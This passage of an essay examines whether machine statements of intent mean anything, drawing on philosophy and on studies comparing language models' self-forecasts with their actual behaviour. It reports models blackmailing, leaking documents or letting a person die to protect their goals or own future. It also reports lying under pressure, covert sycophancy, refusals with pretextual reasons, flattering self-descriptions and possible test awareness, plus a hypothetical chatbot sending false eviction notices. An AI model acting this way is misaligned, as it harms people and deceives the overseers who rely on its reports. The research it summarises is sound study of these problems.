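Grounding can also be partial. In Sharrock and colleagues' tests, some models could connect the word "butter" with something in a photograph. But when Grok 4 reported a delivery that had not been confirmed, its use of "butter" was probably better grounded than its use of "delivered".

Scripted robots can also have a few such connections between words and the world. Sophia's "hello" to someone whose face it recognised depended on that person being there, though its "I will destroy humans" had no comparable connection to any destruction. But a doorbell that recognises the postman has a similar connection, and few people would say that it understands who the postman is.

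### Evidence from inside language models

Searle's man matches shapes without representing anything that the symbols are about. Researchers can look inside a language model to find out whether it does the same. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict the next move in lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's. Nobody gave the model the rules or a description of the board, but 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal.

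The model could have memorised common sequences of moves, so the researchers trained another model on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That model still predicted legal moves almost without error in the excluded games. The researchers also trained a small separate program to read the contents of each square from the original model's internal activity. This program was wrong less than 2% of the time, compared with about 26% when it read an untrained model's activity.

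Then Li and colleagues changed the model's internal activity so that it represented a disc as having the opposite colour. The model then mostly chose moves that were legal on the altered board. This is the best part of the evidence, because it shows that the model was using its record of the board to choose moves. A later study by Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the record was simpler than Li's group had thought, with each disc marked as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

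A list of Othello moves determines the position exactly, whereas ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly. A system can also give good answers when its internal model of the world is badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and its directions got much worse when the researchers forced detours.

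In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas before the model answered Austin. When they replaced this activity with activity corresponding to California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model worked out the answer in two steps and had not just learned that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital".

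The researchers also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, activity for the word "rabbit" was already present, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit". A program that produces one word at a time can therefore choose a word well in advance and write towards it.

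These traces came from a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Searle could also point out that a person could carry out every step by hand and still learn nothing about Texas. The findings don't refute that argument, but they show an important difference from ELIZA, which treated "hate" and "photocopy" the same way.

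### Concepts that models define and misapply

Other tests reveal mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

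They argue that an examiner can ask a student only a few of the possible questions about haikus, but that this is usually enough because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a language model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, its answers to those few questions may show nothing about how it would answer the rest. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed a Russian empress.

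Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed in about 40% of attempts to write an example of it and about 40% of attempts to edit one. When asked to recognise examples, they misjudged about 28% of them. The published failure rate for this task is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that pure guessing would score 100%.

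In a separate check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model which it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so only about 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 was little better than the others at recognising examples, so some of its failures seem to come from consistent disagreement with the answer key, which may sometimes be wrong on questions such as whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias.

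The study would also be more convincing if it included scores from people. The researchers give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it. The researchers did check whether a definition was too easy a requirement, by crediting a model with understanding only if it also recognised several examples correctly. Performance on further questions improved only modestly.

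All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The pattern is still informative because it reverses a common human one. Most people can use the word "irony" fairly well but would struggle to define it. A language model can learn to produce a definition without learning to apply it, because definitions appear repeatedly in its training text. This doesn't conflict with the Othello result, since a model may represent some things accurately and others patchily, yet discuss them all with much the same fluency.

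### Three senses of understanding

Some of this disagreement arises because "understanding" can mean at least three things: using words correctly in new cases, connecting them to the things they stand for, or being conscious of what they mean. A person blind from birth can use "scarlet" correctly in new sentences. A dog that fetches its ball on command connects "ball" to the ball, but can't use the word in a sentence. A student can be sure that she has grasped a proof and then fail to apply it, so feeling that one understands doesn't guarantee correct use.

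| Sense of understanding | Scripted robot such as Sophia | Language model that only chats | Language model in a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using words correctly in new cases | Only where a prepared rule happens to fit | Across most subjects, with odd lapses | Across most subjects, with odd lapses |
| Connecting words to things | For a few cues, such as a familiar face | Mostly through what people have written | Directly for some words, but unreliably |
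| Conscious grasp | No evidence | Disputed | Disputed |

Turing's oral examination and the studies of misapplied concepts both test correct use. The evidence from inside models is also relevant, because a program that keeps track of the board is more likely to handle a new position correctly. Searle's argument doesn't count against understanding in the sense of correct use, because the room he describes answers every question as well as a native speaker.

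Harnad, like Bender and Koller, is concerned with how words connect to things. The Othello model doesn't show such a connection, since it learned how a board works without any link to a real one. A language model that only chats has an indirect connection, because the people who wrote its training text had seen butter and bears. People dispute whether a connection through other people's words is enough, though most of us rely on one for words such as "quark" and "dodo".

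The Chinese room is most persuasive about conscious grasp. The man knows what it is like to understand a story in English, and he can tell that nothing like it happens when he handles the Chinese symbols. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support that change. Someone could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot is conscious in the way a dog is without understanding language. None of the tests and experiments above can detect conscious grasp, and a model's claim to have it is weak evidence, like its expressions of affection.

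When asked whether it wants to destroy humans, a current language model can also explain the question, describe what destroying humans would involve, and explain why "Please say no" is funny. There is little reason to think Sophia's software could do any of this in 2016. The model therefore understands its answer, at least in the sense that it can use the words correctly, and this would be equally true if the answer were a lie.

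## What would make a robot's sentence a statement of intent

A speaker can understand the sentence "I will destroy humans" without intending to destroy anyone. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what else a speaker needs to state an intention. They mostly had people in mind, but their accounts give a fairly clear idea of what to look for in a machine.

### Intentions and predictions

The same words can express an intention or make a prediction. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) separated the two by asking how a speaker would justify the words. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) gives the example "I am going to fail this exam". One student might justify this by saying that he has failed every other exam in the course, which is evidence that he will fail this one. Another might say that he wants to annoy his parents, which is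 a reason for failing, so his sentence expressed an intention.

The question "Why?" can therefore be a request for a cause or for a reason for acting. A blown fuse may be the cause of the lights going out, and needing more coffee may be a man's reason for walking out of a lecture. For Anscombe, a statement about the future expresses an intention when "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting. She allows "for no particular reason" as an answer, so the speaker doesn't need an elaborate motive.

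If someone had asked why Sophia would destroy humans, an engineer could have given the cause, which was that the software selected that line. The robot would probably have answered no better than it did in Lisbon, where it said it wasn't sure why it loved humans. A language model playing a villain would give a much better answer, perhaps that humans are ruining the planet. But it may have come up with that reason only because someone asked. People do this too, and Speaks points out that a self-deceived person can be wrong about why he acts. So a good answer to "Why?" doesn't show that the reason guides anything. Anscombe thought that to understand intention, we should look first at what people do.

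She also compared two lists, in an example that Thompson (1998) recounts in *Intention*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the shopper's list has butter on it but he picks up margarine, he corrects the mistake by changing what is in the basket. If the detective has written "butter" for the margarine, the detective corrects the mistake by changing his list. An intention is like the shopper's list, because someone who intends something tries to make the world match it. As far as anyone knows, nothing in Sophia's software treated human survival as a mistake to correct.

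Humanity's survival since 2016 proves little by itself. Anscombe distinguishes two ways an expression of intention can turn out false. A man who says he will repay a loan may be lying, or he may mean it and then spend the money.

### Intentions as plans

The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention involves a commitment, which makes it more than a strong desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he held that intentions control conduct, and that people reason from them about what to do next and tend to keep them without reconsidering.

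Suppose a woman intends to visit her sister in Leeds on Saturday. Her plan is only partial, so she looks up trains, and she turns down a lunch in London because she can't do both. If the railway cancels her train, she considers taking the coach but doesn't reconsider whether to go. A woman who merely wants to visit her sister might do none of this.

Bratman also claimed that it is irrational to have conflicting intentions, or to intend an end but not the means one believes necessary. Some philosophers call these requirements a myth. Their dispute is about how people ought to think, while whether a machine has intentions is a simpler issue. There is little reason to say a system is committed to an outcome if it never takes or even considers any step towards it.

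Some followers of Anscombe deny that intention is a mental state at all. They think someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, even if they have barely begun. The encyclopedia gives an example that is hard to fit with this view, in which someone plans to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which takes no preparation. But Bratman and these critics both connect intention with what a person does or would do. This helps in studying machines, because their actions are easier to record than any feelings they may have.

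### What the speaker means the hearer to recognise

A person can reveal an intention without telling anyone about it. The woman in the example might leave her ticket to Leeds on the kitchen table, where her husband finds it. The British philosopher Paul Grice explained the difference between revealing and telling in his 1957 article *Meaning*. He compared showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The man would learn about the scene from the photograph even if he came across it by accident, but he would learn about it from the drawing only if he realised that whoever drew it was trying to tell him something. Grice argued that a speaker means something by a sentence when she intends it to affect her hearer through his recognising that intention.

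This account is hard for a machine to satisfy because it requires an intention about what goes on in someone else's mind. Not everyone thinks words need such an intention to have meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a proposal that a language model's text could have meaning because the model belongs to our linguistic community. They also imagine someone with ordinary beliefs and desires who pronounces French sentences without knowing the language. Whether those sentences mean anything when she says them is a separate question from whether she has a mind. Similarly, "I will destroy humans" means something in English, but this doesn't settle whether Sophia meant it.

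### Four conditions

These accounts suggest four conditions that a speaker must meet for "I will destroy humans" to be a sincere statement of intention:

1. The speaker grasps what the sentence means.
2. The speaker has the aim of destroying humans.
3. The speaker would let this aim shape its plans, for example by looking for means and giving up whatever conflicts with it.
4. The speaker says the sentence because of this aim, in order to let the hearer know about it.

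People can fail each condition separately. A singer who has learned an aria by sound fails the first. Schwarzenegger failed the second when he played a killer robot. A man who daydreams about ruining his employer but would never act on it fails the third.

The fourth condition is easier to overlook. Suppose an actor secretly plans to murder his co-star, and the script has him tell her "I will kill you". He understands the line, has the aim and has bought the poison. But he says it because it is in the script, and would say it even if he adored her. The sentence is true, yet it doesn't state his intention. A machine could be in this position if it had a dangerous aim and happened to repeat a threat from a film.

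The aim must also be connected to the sentence in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, but whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes involuntarily. His intention causes the shaking, but he does not shake intentionally. Similarly, a spy whose plans made her talk about them in her sleep would reveal them without stating them.

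None of the conditions explicitly requires consciousness. Anyone persuaded by the Chinese room argument that real understanding must be conscious can add that requirement to the first condition, but the condition then becomes much harder to test.

### Sophia's reply as an agreement

The philosopher J. L. Austin emphasised that people do things by speaking, such as promising, warning and apologising. What was said before a sentence helps show what the speaker did by saying it. Hanson asked whether Sophia wanted to destroy humans, so "Yes, I do" or "No, I don't" would have answered him. But Sophia's reply, "OK, I will destroy humans", has the form of agreeing to a request, like "OK, I'll set the table".

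People often phrase requests as questions about wishes, which makes this mismatch less odd. A father who asks his son "Do you want to set the table?" is making a request. If Sophia's software treated "Do you want to" as the start of a request, it could have produced the reply by putting "OK, I will" before the remaining words. The word "please" in Hanson's next sentence could also have made the whole thing look like a request. His cry of "I take it back" fits this interpretation, since a request is easier to take back than a question about what somebody else wants.

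In the language-learning site VoiceTube's subtitles for a CNBC International video, a man asks Sophia, just before the famous question, whether it likes talking with him. It answers, "Yes. Talking to people is my primary function." So the robot could answer a question about its likes in the normal way, at least when it had a suitable line. Its next reply takes a different form, which may mean that a different rule produced it, though CNBC may have moved the two exchanges closer together in editing.

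All of this is inference from the wording. If Audrey Brown wrote the line in full, as Riccio's account suggests, she may have chosen "OK" because it is funny for a robot to agree so readily to destroy humanity. Only a software log from that day could confirm what happened, and it would need to show what text the speech recogniser returned, which rule matched it, and whether the reply was a stored line or a template the program filled in.

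If the reply was an agreement, it had the form of a commitment. But Austin observed that an actor's promise on stage is hollow because nobody takes on an obligation. An agreement is hollow in much the same way if the software that produces it keeps no record of it and would do nothing differently afterwards.

### Intentions that belong to a writer

A machine can also convey a person's commitment. When a plumber records "I'll call you back on Monday" on his answering machine, callers can hold him to it, although the machine won't make the call. Philosophers say such a sentence has derived meaning, because its meaning comes from the people who made it or use it.

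The writer's intention can differ from the one the words express. Riccio wrote lines for a robot modelled on Albert Einstein that covered for its lapses. When it could not process what someone had said, it might apologise and say it had been thinking about how black holes bend time and space. Riccio invented this excuse to make the malfunction charming. Brown likewise told him that, because Sophia's speech recognition was poor, she wrote the robot as impatient for the world to catch up. If she wrote the threat for publicity, her intention also differed from the one it expresses.

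A scripted threat can still be serious. If a kidnapper programs a robot to deliver a ransom demand, the police should take it seriously, because the kidnapper means what the robot says. Learning that a line was scripted is therefore a reason to find out who wrote it and why.

Such a person is often harder to find behind a language model's sentence. The people who commissioned GPT-3's essay in *The Guardian* wanted it to be reassuring, so its promise of peace partly served their purpose. But when a companion chatbot tells a user that it will never leave her, probably nobody wrote that sentence or read it beforehand. Its developer may have wanted the chatbot to sound affectionate without meaning to promise this user anything. If the sentence states an intention, the intention has to be the chatbot's own.

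### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account makes it relatively easy for a machine to have intentions. We can predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits or its program, but it is usually quicker to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. He argued that if it predicts a system's behaviour reliably in varied circumstances, the system really has beliefs and desires, and that there is no deeper fact about its mind to discover.

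An object doesn't have a desire just because assuming one correctly predicts what it does. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anyone who knows that lecterns are heavy and have no motor can already predict this without assuming a desire.

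Sophia's threat fails Dennett's test too. Anyone who believed the robot wanted to destroy humans would have expected it to protect that wish or look for opportunities to act on it, and been surprised by its speeches at summits. Someone who knew about the scripts would have predicted much more of what it did.

Language models are a harder case. We can predict much of what an assistant writes by assuming that it wants to be helpful, including its answers to questions nobody has asked before. But a few lines of instructions can make the same model write like a sarcastic pirate or a murderous computer, and those predictions then fail. Dennett could say that the model's desires change with its instructions, but one could also say that it has no settled desires and plays whatever part it is given.

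### Role play with real tools

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue for the second view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In their account, a language model continues a conversation as some character would, drawing on the many characters in its training text. Threatened computers in fiction often fight back, so a model may well talk as they do when a conversation resembles such a story. The authors discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. They conclude that the program was playing a character with a survival instinct, and that no agent with its own aims was behind the character.

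Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can say that it has thought of one, answer every question consistently, and finally reveal the object. But if the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a chatbot that says "I will destroy humans" could have no settled intention, since another attempt might produce "I would never hurt anyone".

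Repeating the question can also reveal what kind of falsehood a chatbot has produced. Shanahan and colleagues expect made-up answers to vary a lot between attempts, and answers based on wrong information from training to stay the same. A chatbot playing a deceptive character may also give stable answers. In their example, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer lies to one buyer about a car's age and to another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. An investigator could catch the lie by posing as both buyers. The same method would help test stated intentions, because a commitment should stay the same when the listener changes.

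The argument is weaker for a program that can keep notes. Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, which would give it something to stick to, much as Bratman's planners have. They were also writing about models that had not yet been trained further to act as assistants, and they acknowledge that such training may blur the line between the model and the character.

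Calling a chatbot's words role play is least reassuring when the chatbot can act. Suppose a landlord's chatbot is told to play a ruthless property manager, and it can read files and send emails. It writes "I will get the tenants out by June", finds their addresses and sends them false legal notices. Knowing that the chatbot was only playing a part would not comfort the tenants. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and say that once a character can affect the world, the distinction between playing an agent and being one looks "a little moot".

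Their own view also suggests that calling something role play explains where an aim came from but doesn't remove it. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't kill anyone, because he has aims of his own, such as finishing the scene. If a language model has no aims apart from its character's, nothing similar holds the character back, and the character's aim shapes the emails.

Someone who thinks the chatbot is only playing a part can reply that such an aim may be very shallow. A determined human landlord wouldn't forget about the eviction because a tenant asked him to talk like a pirate, but a chatbot might. This is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot meets the third condition, though how good depends on how long the character lasts. If the chatbot pursues the eviction for weeks, works around obstacles and ignores distractions, the fact that it is playing a part no longer seems a reason to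 doubt its intent.

### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that asking whether a chatbot lies or makes honest mistakes wrongly assumes that it has some concern for the truth. In their view, a language model has none because its makers designed it to produce humanlike text. They borrow the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for the truth.

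They distinguish soft bullshit, which only requires this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They suggest more tentatively that it also produces the hard kind if its design gives it intentions, because it is designed to seem concerned with truth. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) concludes that ChatGPT can mislead people, but not intentionally, since it would first have to judge something unreliable and then decide to present it as reliable.

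If this is right, "I will destroy humans" from a chatbot is no more a confession than "I love them" is. But the argument infers what a model is like from what developers trained it to do. Goldstein and Levinstein object to similar reasoning because keeping track of the world may be a good way to predict words. Representing some physics, for example, helps a model continue a physics textbook well. A model with no interest in truth could still contain accurate information and use it.

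Indifference to truth also matters less for statements of intention than for ordinary claims, because an agent can make a stated intention true by acting on it, whereas a chatbot can't change who won a football tournament. An agent that writes "I will delete these files" may read that sentence a moment later and delete them, even if it produced the sentence only because it sounded right.

### The case for real beliefs and desires

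Goldstein and Levinstein only partly defend the view that language models have minds. They argue that to have beliefs and desires, a model must represent the world and have stable tendencies to act on those representations. They think the evidence for the first requirement is strong, and the Othello model is one of their examples. They are much less certain that models meet the second. Behaviour in games suggests that models can form complex plans, but they conclude that the data are not decisive. They want to know whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals.

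Programs that use a language model to plan and act may have a better claim to intent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these "language agents" can have beliefs and desires under many theories of what those states are. The main exception is a theory that defines mental states by the exact role they play in human psychology, since these programs work very differently from human minds.

Another argument is that beliefs could be useful to a language model. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who compare predicting text to practical problems such as investing, or getting from Prague to Toronto. People form accurate beliefs because doing so helps them solve such problems, and a model might form them because doing so helps it predict words. Levinstein and Herrmann regard the matter as "largely an empirical" one, so settling it would require examining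 particular models.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), claiming that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans", with beliefs and desires behind what it says (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They point out that we make sense of chatbots by attributing a network of attitudes and abilities to them. If a chatbot answers our question, it presumably understood the question, knew something relevant and chose to tell us.

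This describes well how people talk about chatbots, but people also interpreted ELIZA this way, even though Weizenbaum had programmed it to reply using a table of keywords. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the interpretation soon fails for ELIZA but rarely does for ChatGPT. That reply is fair for belief but less convincing for intention, because a conversation gives few chances to see whether a chatbot sticks to a plan. Someone who thinks ChatGPT knows the capital of France could still doubt that it intends anything beyond its current reply.

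### Applying the conditions to four machines

The four conditions give different results for different systems. The table applies them to Sophia's threat, to the statement in GPT-3's essay that it had no desire to wipe out humans, to a robot like those in Butter-Bench that says it will bring the butter, and to an imaginary agent that a museum has asked to move its photographs to new storage. The agent writes "I will delete the old copies when the transfer is complete" and puts deletion last in its list of steps. When the transfer breaks off halfway, the agent restarts it, postpones the deletion, checks that every photograph has arrived, and then deletes the old copies.

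| Condition | Sophia, 2016 | Prompted essay | Language-model robot | Agent with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the content | No evidence | Partly, in the sense of using words correctly | Mostly | Yes, in the sense of using words correctly |
| Has the aim | No evidence | No evidence | For the length of the task, if it keeps to it | Yes, during the task |
| Lets the aim shape plans | No, since its chat script chose only words and gestures | No, since it could only write | Sometimes, but unreliably | Yes |
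| Speaks because of the aim | Probably not, if a writer supplied the line | Probably not, since people set the theme | Uncertain | Probably |

The essay's sentence denies a desire, so the middle conditions change slightly. For GPT-3 to meet them, its lack of that desire would have had to affect what it did, but all it could do was write.

The agent can have an intention even if its aim came from the museum. Employees get many of their aims from an employer, and an archivist who plans to delete old copies on her manager's instructions still intends to delete them. The agent may lack any reason of its own to care about the photographs, but the four conditions don't require one.

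The museum could check the fourth condition by changing the agent's list so that the old copies stay, then asking the agent what it will do next. If the agent now says it will keep them, its sentence depends on its plan. If it still says it will delete them, it was probably repeating what people usually say when they move files.

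## Whether what machines say they want predicts what they do

It would be useful to know in advance how well a machine's statements predict what it will do, especially when waiting to find out would be dangerous. A museum can wait to see whether its software agent deletes some old files as it said it would, but nobody would want to wait to see whether a robot that says it will destroy humans means it. Researchers have started to study this by comparing what language models say about themselves with what they do.

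Economists distinguish a stated preference, which is what someone says they would choose, from a revealed preference, which is what they choose when they have to act on the choice. A man may tell a survey that he prefers documentaries but spend his evenings watching quiz shows. Both terms apply to machines too, although it is less clear what a language model gives up by doing one task instead of another.

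A true statement about oneself can still give other people little new information. If nearly all taxi drivers slow down near schools, a driver who says that he does has told his passengers only what they would have expected. If he says that he speeds on the coast road after midnight, and he does, they have learned something about him in particular. Similarly, a language model's statement that it would never blackmail anyone is no evidence about that particular model's goals if we could predict its behaviour just as well from what we know about AI assistants in general.

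### Models' forecasts of their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison with nine sets of tests on nine language models. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave twelve entries. One set of tests measured knowledge, and the other eight measured behaviour such as favouring some loan applicants because of their age, sex or race, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer, and blackmail.

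To test whether models give in to pushback, the researchers asked each model 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. A user then insisted that a different option was correct, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Separately, they described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would give in. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, answered 0 for every subject.

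The researchers scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means they show no such relation. Suppose a model gives in on 5% of its correct answers in geography, 20% in law and 40% in philosophy. Forecasts of 15%, 30% and 50% are each 10 points too high, but they correlate perfectly because they differ between subjects exactly as the measured rates do. Llama forecast zero for every subject, which doesn't show where it is weakest, so it scored 0. When Llama saw the exact questions and the user's pushback, its forecasts scored 0.20. The researchers got 0.37 without asking Llama anything, by averaging how often the other models had given in on each subject.

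The next table gives the average correlations across all nine sets of tests.

| What the model had to go on | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, but a model with special knowledge of itself should have done better when asked about itself. What other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. That comparison isn't quite fair, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. But Blandfort and Pawar also gave models records of past test results. On average, a model given its own record predicted its remaining results no better than it predicted another model's remaining results from that model's record.

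They conclude that models have learned a general theory of how AI assistants behave and repeat it in the first person. Using the first person did make the answers more flattering. On the six sets of tests where a high rate means bad behaviour, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher rates for themselves.

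A flattering forecast can be the more accurate one. In one test, models could score more points on an exam by choosing an answer they believed was wrong. Their forecasts about themselves were 2 percentage points too low on average, while their forecasts about AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high. But the self-forecasts depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, one model's average forecast fell from 75% to zero.

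The blackmail tests best show why a model's statement that it "would not" do something is hard to use as evidence. In these scenarios, a model can protect its goals or its own future by blackmailing someone, leaking documents or letting a person die. The models read the full scenario, including the emails, and nearly always predicted that they would do this 0% of the time. That was correct for five of the twelve entries, including both versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which never took the harmful option. It was wrong for the other seven, and the measured rate reached 85% in one version of the lethal scenario. The denials alone could not have distinguished the two groups. The researchers add that the well-behaved models may have recognised that they were being tested.

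The correlation of 0.04 measures whether a model can predict which situations bring out its bad behaviour, so it doesn't mean that models' descriptions of themselves are nearly always false. The researchers had to leave out cases like those five because a correlation can't count it as a success when a model correctly says that it never does something. Models do seem able to predict a little about which situations matter, since forecasts from the exact items still improved predictions slightly after the researchers had allowed for how other models behaved.

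Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models got better at forecasting the kind of behaviour in the records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so the records may no longer have been accurate.

### Choices that models have to carry out

Researchers can also observe what a model chooses instead of asking it for a forecast. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on whichever they picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed this pattern more strongly.

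In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome to the person asking, and would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". It is covert because a user who gets an answer to another question can't tell which question the model avoided.

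The models' favourite questions were ones Wang and colleagues had built from the models' own writing. The researchers let the models write freely, worked out which questions would produce such texts, and offered these alongside real questions from the website Quora. They describe the preference as seeking "leisure", in inverted commas. A more mundane explanation is that a program that tends to write about a topic when it can write about anything will also tend to pick questions that lead to that topic. That would be a stable tendency, which is all the researchers mean by a preference, but it wouldn't show that the model enjoys anything.

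These experiments improve on surveys because the model has to act on its answer. This makes a person's answer more trustworthy, since someone who hates alphabetising is unlikely to choose an hour of it. Wang and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they treat the task itself as the stake, but it works only if a model minds doing some tasks more than others. The experiments also didn't test what a model does when something stops it from doing the task it chose. A model that always chooses to write metaphors may not have writing them as a goal if it makes no effort to return to them after being stopped.

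How well stated and revealed preferences match depends a good deal on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They inferred a second ranking from how the models resolved 3,000 moral dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to pick a value every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the abstract comparisons, because only its firmer preferences counted. When models could give these answers to the dilemmas too, many seldom took a side, and their correlations fell to around zero or below.

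The dilemmas were imaginary, so Wang and colleagues would probably not count the choices as revealed preferences. They make this objection to an earlier study that asked models about runaway trolleys. Mahajan's results are still a good reason to distrust any single figure for how closely a model's choices follow its values. Mahajan and colleagues also tried giving models their own stated rankings as instructions before the dilemmas, and this often made the models' choices match those rankings less closely.

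A model's description of how it weighs one mistake against another can also be wrong. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From these two answers they could work out how heavily a model must weigh each kind of mistake for its decisions to make sense.

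Leaving deferral aside, suppose the probability of disease is p, the harm from a false alarm is F and the harm from a missed case is M. Diagnosing the disease has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and ruling it out has an expected harm of p × M, so diagnosing is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a model's answers rate a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose the disease whenever the probability exceeds one in six, or about 17%. If it diagnoses the disease only when the probability exceeds 50%, its decisions treat the two mistakes as equally bad, which contradicts the rating in its answers.

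Yamin and colleagues tried this with four kinds of diagnosis and models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The models' decisions were fairly consistent. But all of the models were poor at describing the weights their decisions implied, and these weights predicted their actions much better than their stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reports a similar gap in games of strategy. Its results suggest that models put more weight on a partner's winnings and on the environment when answering standard preference questions than when playing the games, which makes their answers more flattering than their play.

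### Advice, refusals and effort

Some preferences carry over into other behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which recipient they preferred in every possible pair of 72 potential donation recipients. The researchers then posed as a user asking for advice on where to donate. The models' recommendations closely matched their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

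This is limited evidence, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are better evidence. Models sometimes declined to give advice, and the researchers repeated the request until they got an answer. They had to repeat it more often for recipients lower in the model's stated preferences, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences. A user who received one polite refusal would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

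The reasons models gave for refusing were not always reliable. In a related test, the user wanted help with a quiz and promised to donate any prize money. Some models refused on the grounds that helping would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that it mattered who would receive the donation. People do this too, as when someone who dislikes the host of a party excuses himself by saying he has to be up early.

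Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. In the same quiz, two of the five models answered slightly more accurately when a preferred recipient would benefit. One of these got 89.5% right for its favourite recipients and 88.9% for its least favourite. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed none. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, though they ran too few of these to detect a small effect.

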